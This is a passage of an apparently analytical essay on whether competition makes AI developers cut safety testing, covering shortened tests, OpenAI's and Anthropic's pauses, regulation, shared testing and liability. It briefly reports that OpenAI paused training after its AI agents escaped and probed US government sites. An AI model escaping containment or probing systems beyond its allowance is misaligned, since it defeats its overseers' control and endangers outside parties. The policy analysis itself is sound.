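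Competitive pressure could lead developers to drop checks or spend less time on each, and there is more public evidence of the second. Since 2023, developers have announced many new checks and few removals, while testers say they have less time. Removing a published check attracts criticism, but few people outside the company notice when a developer cuts a test from three weeks to three days.

A developer can shorten a test until it loses most of its value and still truthfully report that it ran the test and found nothing. For example, cutting a test from 3,000 attempts to 300 lowers the chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least once from 95% to 26%.

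Dropping one check is sometimes a better way to save time than shortening them all. Suppose three independent checks each catch 80 of 100 failures, and the developer has to cut its testing time by a third. If it drops one check, the other two together still catch 96. If it shortens all three, and each catches a third fewer failures, together they catch about 90. Shortening may be better if each check finds most of its failures early, or if the dropped check would have been the only one able to detect a certain kind of failure.

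A developer can add checks while its standard of assurance falls. Anyone looking for corner-cutting therefore needs to know how many hours testers had and how many attempts they made, as well as which tests the developer ran.

### Developers that slowed down anyway

OpenAI's first training pause in 2026 suggests that competition doesn't always push companies to cut corners. According to 刘, the company's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's investors were disappointed, yet it stopped some of its most important training for two weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases, not the models due soon.

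In September, OpenAI paused again after another agent escaped. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and red-teamed the repair. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

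Both pauses followed serious failures, and the first came after a widely reported attack on another company. They show that a visible accident can outweigh competitive pressure for a while, but they are much weaker evidence about what a developer does when a danger is only suspected.

Anthropic's delay is more useful for that purpose, because Amodei says no incident caused it. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It planned to use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. Constantin adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier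 models until its misuse classifiers improved, and that some launches had slipped.

Most of this is alignment and security work, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on checks, but it is the kind of voluntary sacrifice that the simple race model rules out. Anthropic was also under pressure to be more careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. If such criticism contributed to the delay, then cutting corners has consequences for a company even when customers can't see it.

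Amodei describes how caution can also help a developer recruit. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Job candidates in AI research know more than most customers about how a developer works, so they could reward safety that customers overlook. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

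Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in. Amodei admits that setting an example works best when Anthropic leads the field, and that being ahead also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race for it too, and that a company could also set a good example from second place.

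### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors punished every delay, the price should have fallen. But one morning's price is very weak evidence that investors reward caution.

The shares had been trading for only 11 days and were volatile. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that they had dipped below the $83 offer price a week earlier and rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the news. That implies a price of about $91.50 just before the announcement, so the shares had already gained at least 10% from their low without any news of a delay.

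Other news could also have moved the price. Rumours spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei's essay also called for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors, which investors may have liked more than the delay. A better test would compare share price movements after many delays at several companies with those of similar shares on the same days, but only a few such delays have happened.

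The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it sounds. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the progress towards more capable AI continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is a long time to go without the next model in a close commercial race. The estimate covers only the slowdown, not whatever Anthropic achieves by moving more than 100 people to safety work.

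### Legal minimums

A law that requires everyone to run certain checks makes it harder for rivals to skip them. In the invented example with the original costs, if cutting corners always brings a fine, a fine of more than 3 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If assurance costs 2 more, the fine has to exceed 5. If regulators catch only half of those who cut corners, the fine has to be twice as large.

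Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, with states free to go further. On the day he published this proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Large developers have less to fear from a common rule than from acting alone, and they can afford its fixed costs more easily than small competitors can. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

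The main objection is that a national law cannot bind foreign developers. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move relatively easily, so countries might compete to offer the lightest rules. Condon reports that President Trump cited competition with China as his reason for not "putting on brakes". Lawmakers may also choose the wrong checks. A test written into law is hard to remove once newer models have made it obsolete, and developers required to run it may have less time for a better one. Exempting small developers from the most expensive requirements would reduce the burden of fixed costs, but a small developer can still build a dangerous model.

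### Shared testing

Developers could jointly pay one organisation to test all their models. Suppose a set of evaluations costs $15 million to build and $1 million to run on each model. Five developers with one model each would spend $80 million in total if they each built their own set, but $20 million if they shared one. Sharing would help small developers most, and it would give all of them comparable evidence about their rivals.

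The American nuclear industry has its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real penalties.

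If five developers use one testing organisation, they share its blind spots, whereas one of five separate teams might notice a danger that the others missed. Sharing therefore makes most sense for expensive, well-understood tests, with each developer still searching for new dangers itself. Developers would also have to trust the organisation with their unreleased models.

### Liability

If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have their own reasons to test them. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation, and he doesn't think complying with the regulation should protect a company from lawsuits. Unlike a list of required tests, liability leaves developers free to choose the checks that prevent the most harm.

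Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own, because a company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion accident loses no more from a $500 billion one. It therefore has no financial reason to prevent the larger accident in particular. Askell and colleagues add that courts may be too slow if AI develops rapidly, and that no court can help after a sufficiently large catastrophe. Where liability works, it can also encourage defensive checks, as it sometimes does in medicine. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but insurers have little experience to base prices on.

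### Dropping checks that find little

A developer can cut the cost of being careful without waiting for a law or an agreement. If a check catches almost nothing that the others miss, dropping it saves time and money at little risk. In the invented example, a saving of 1 undoes the earlier cost increase and brings the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 80% back to 60%.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that drops a safety check is removing a redundant one or cutting corners. A company that is late with a release has a strong reason to decide that its slowest check is redundant. A check that has found nothing may still be useful, because the failure it looks for may be rare. Developers could reduce suspicion by deciding in advance what evidence would justify removing a check, testing the check against planted failures, and letting an outside auditor see the results.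 Small developers would benefit most if developers shared these results, because they have the fewest resources to find out which checks are worth running.
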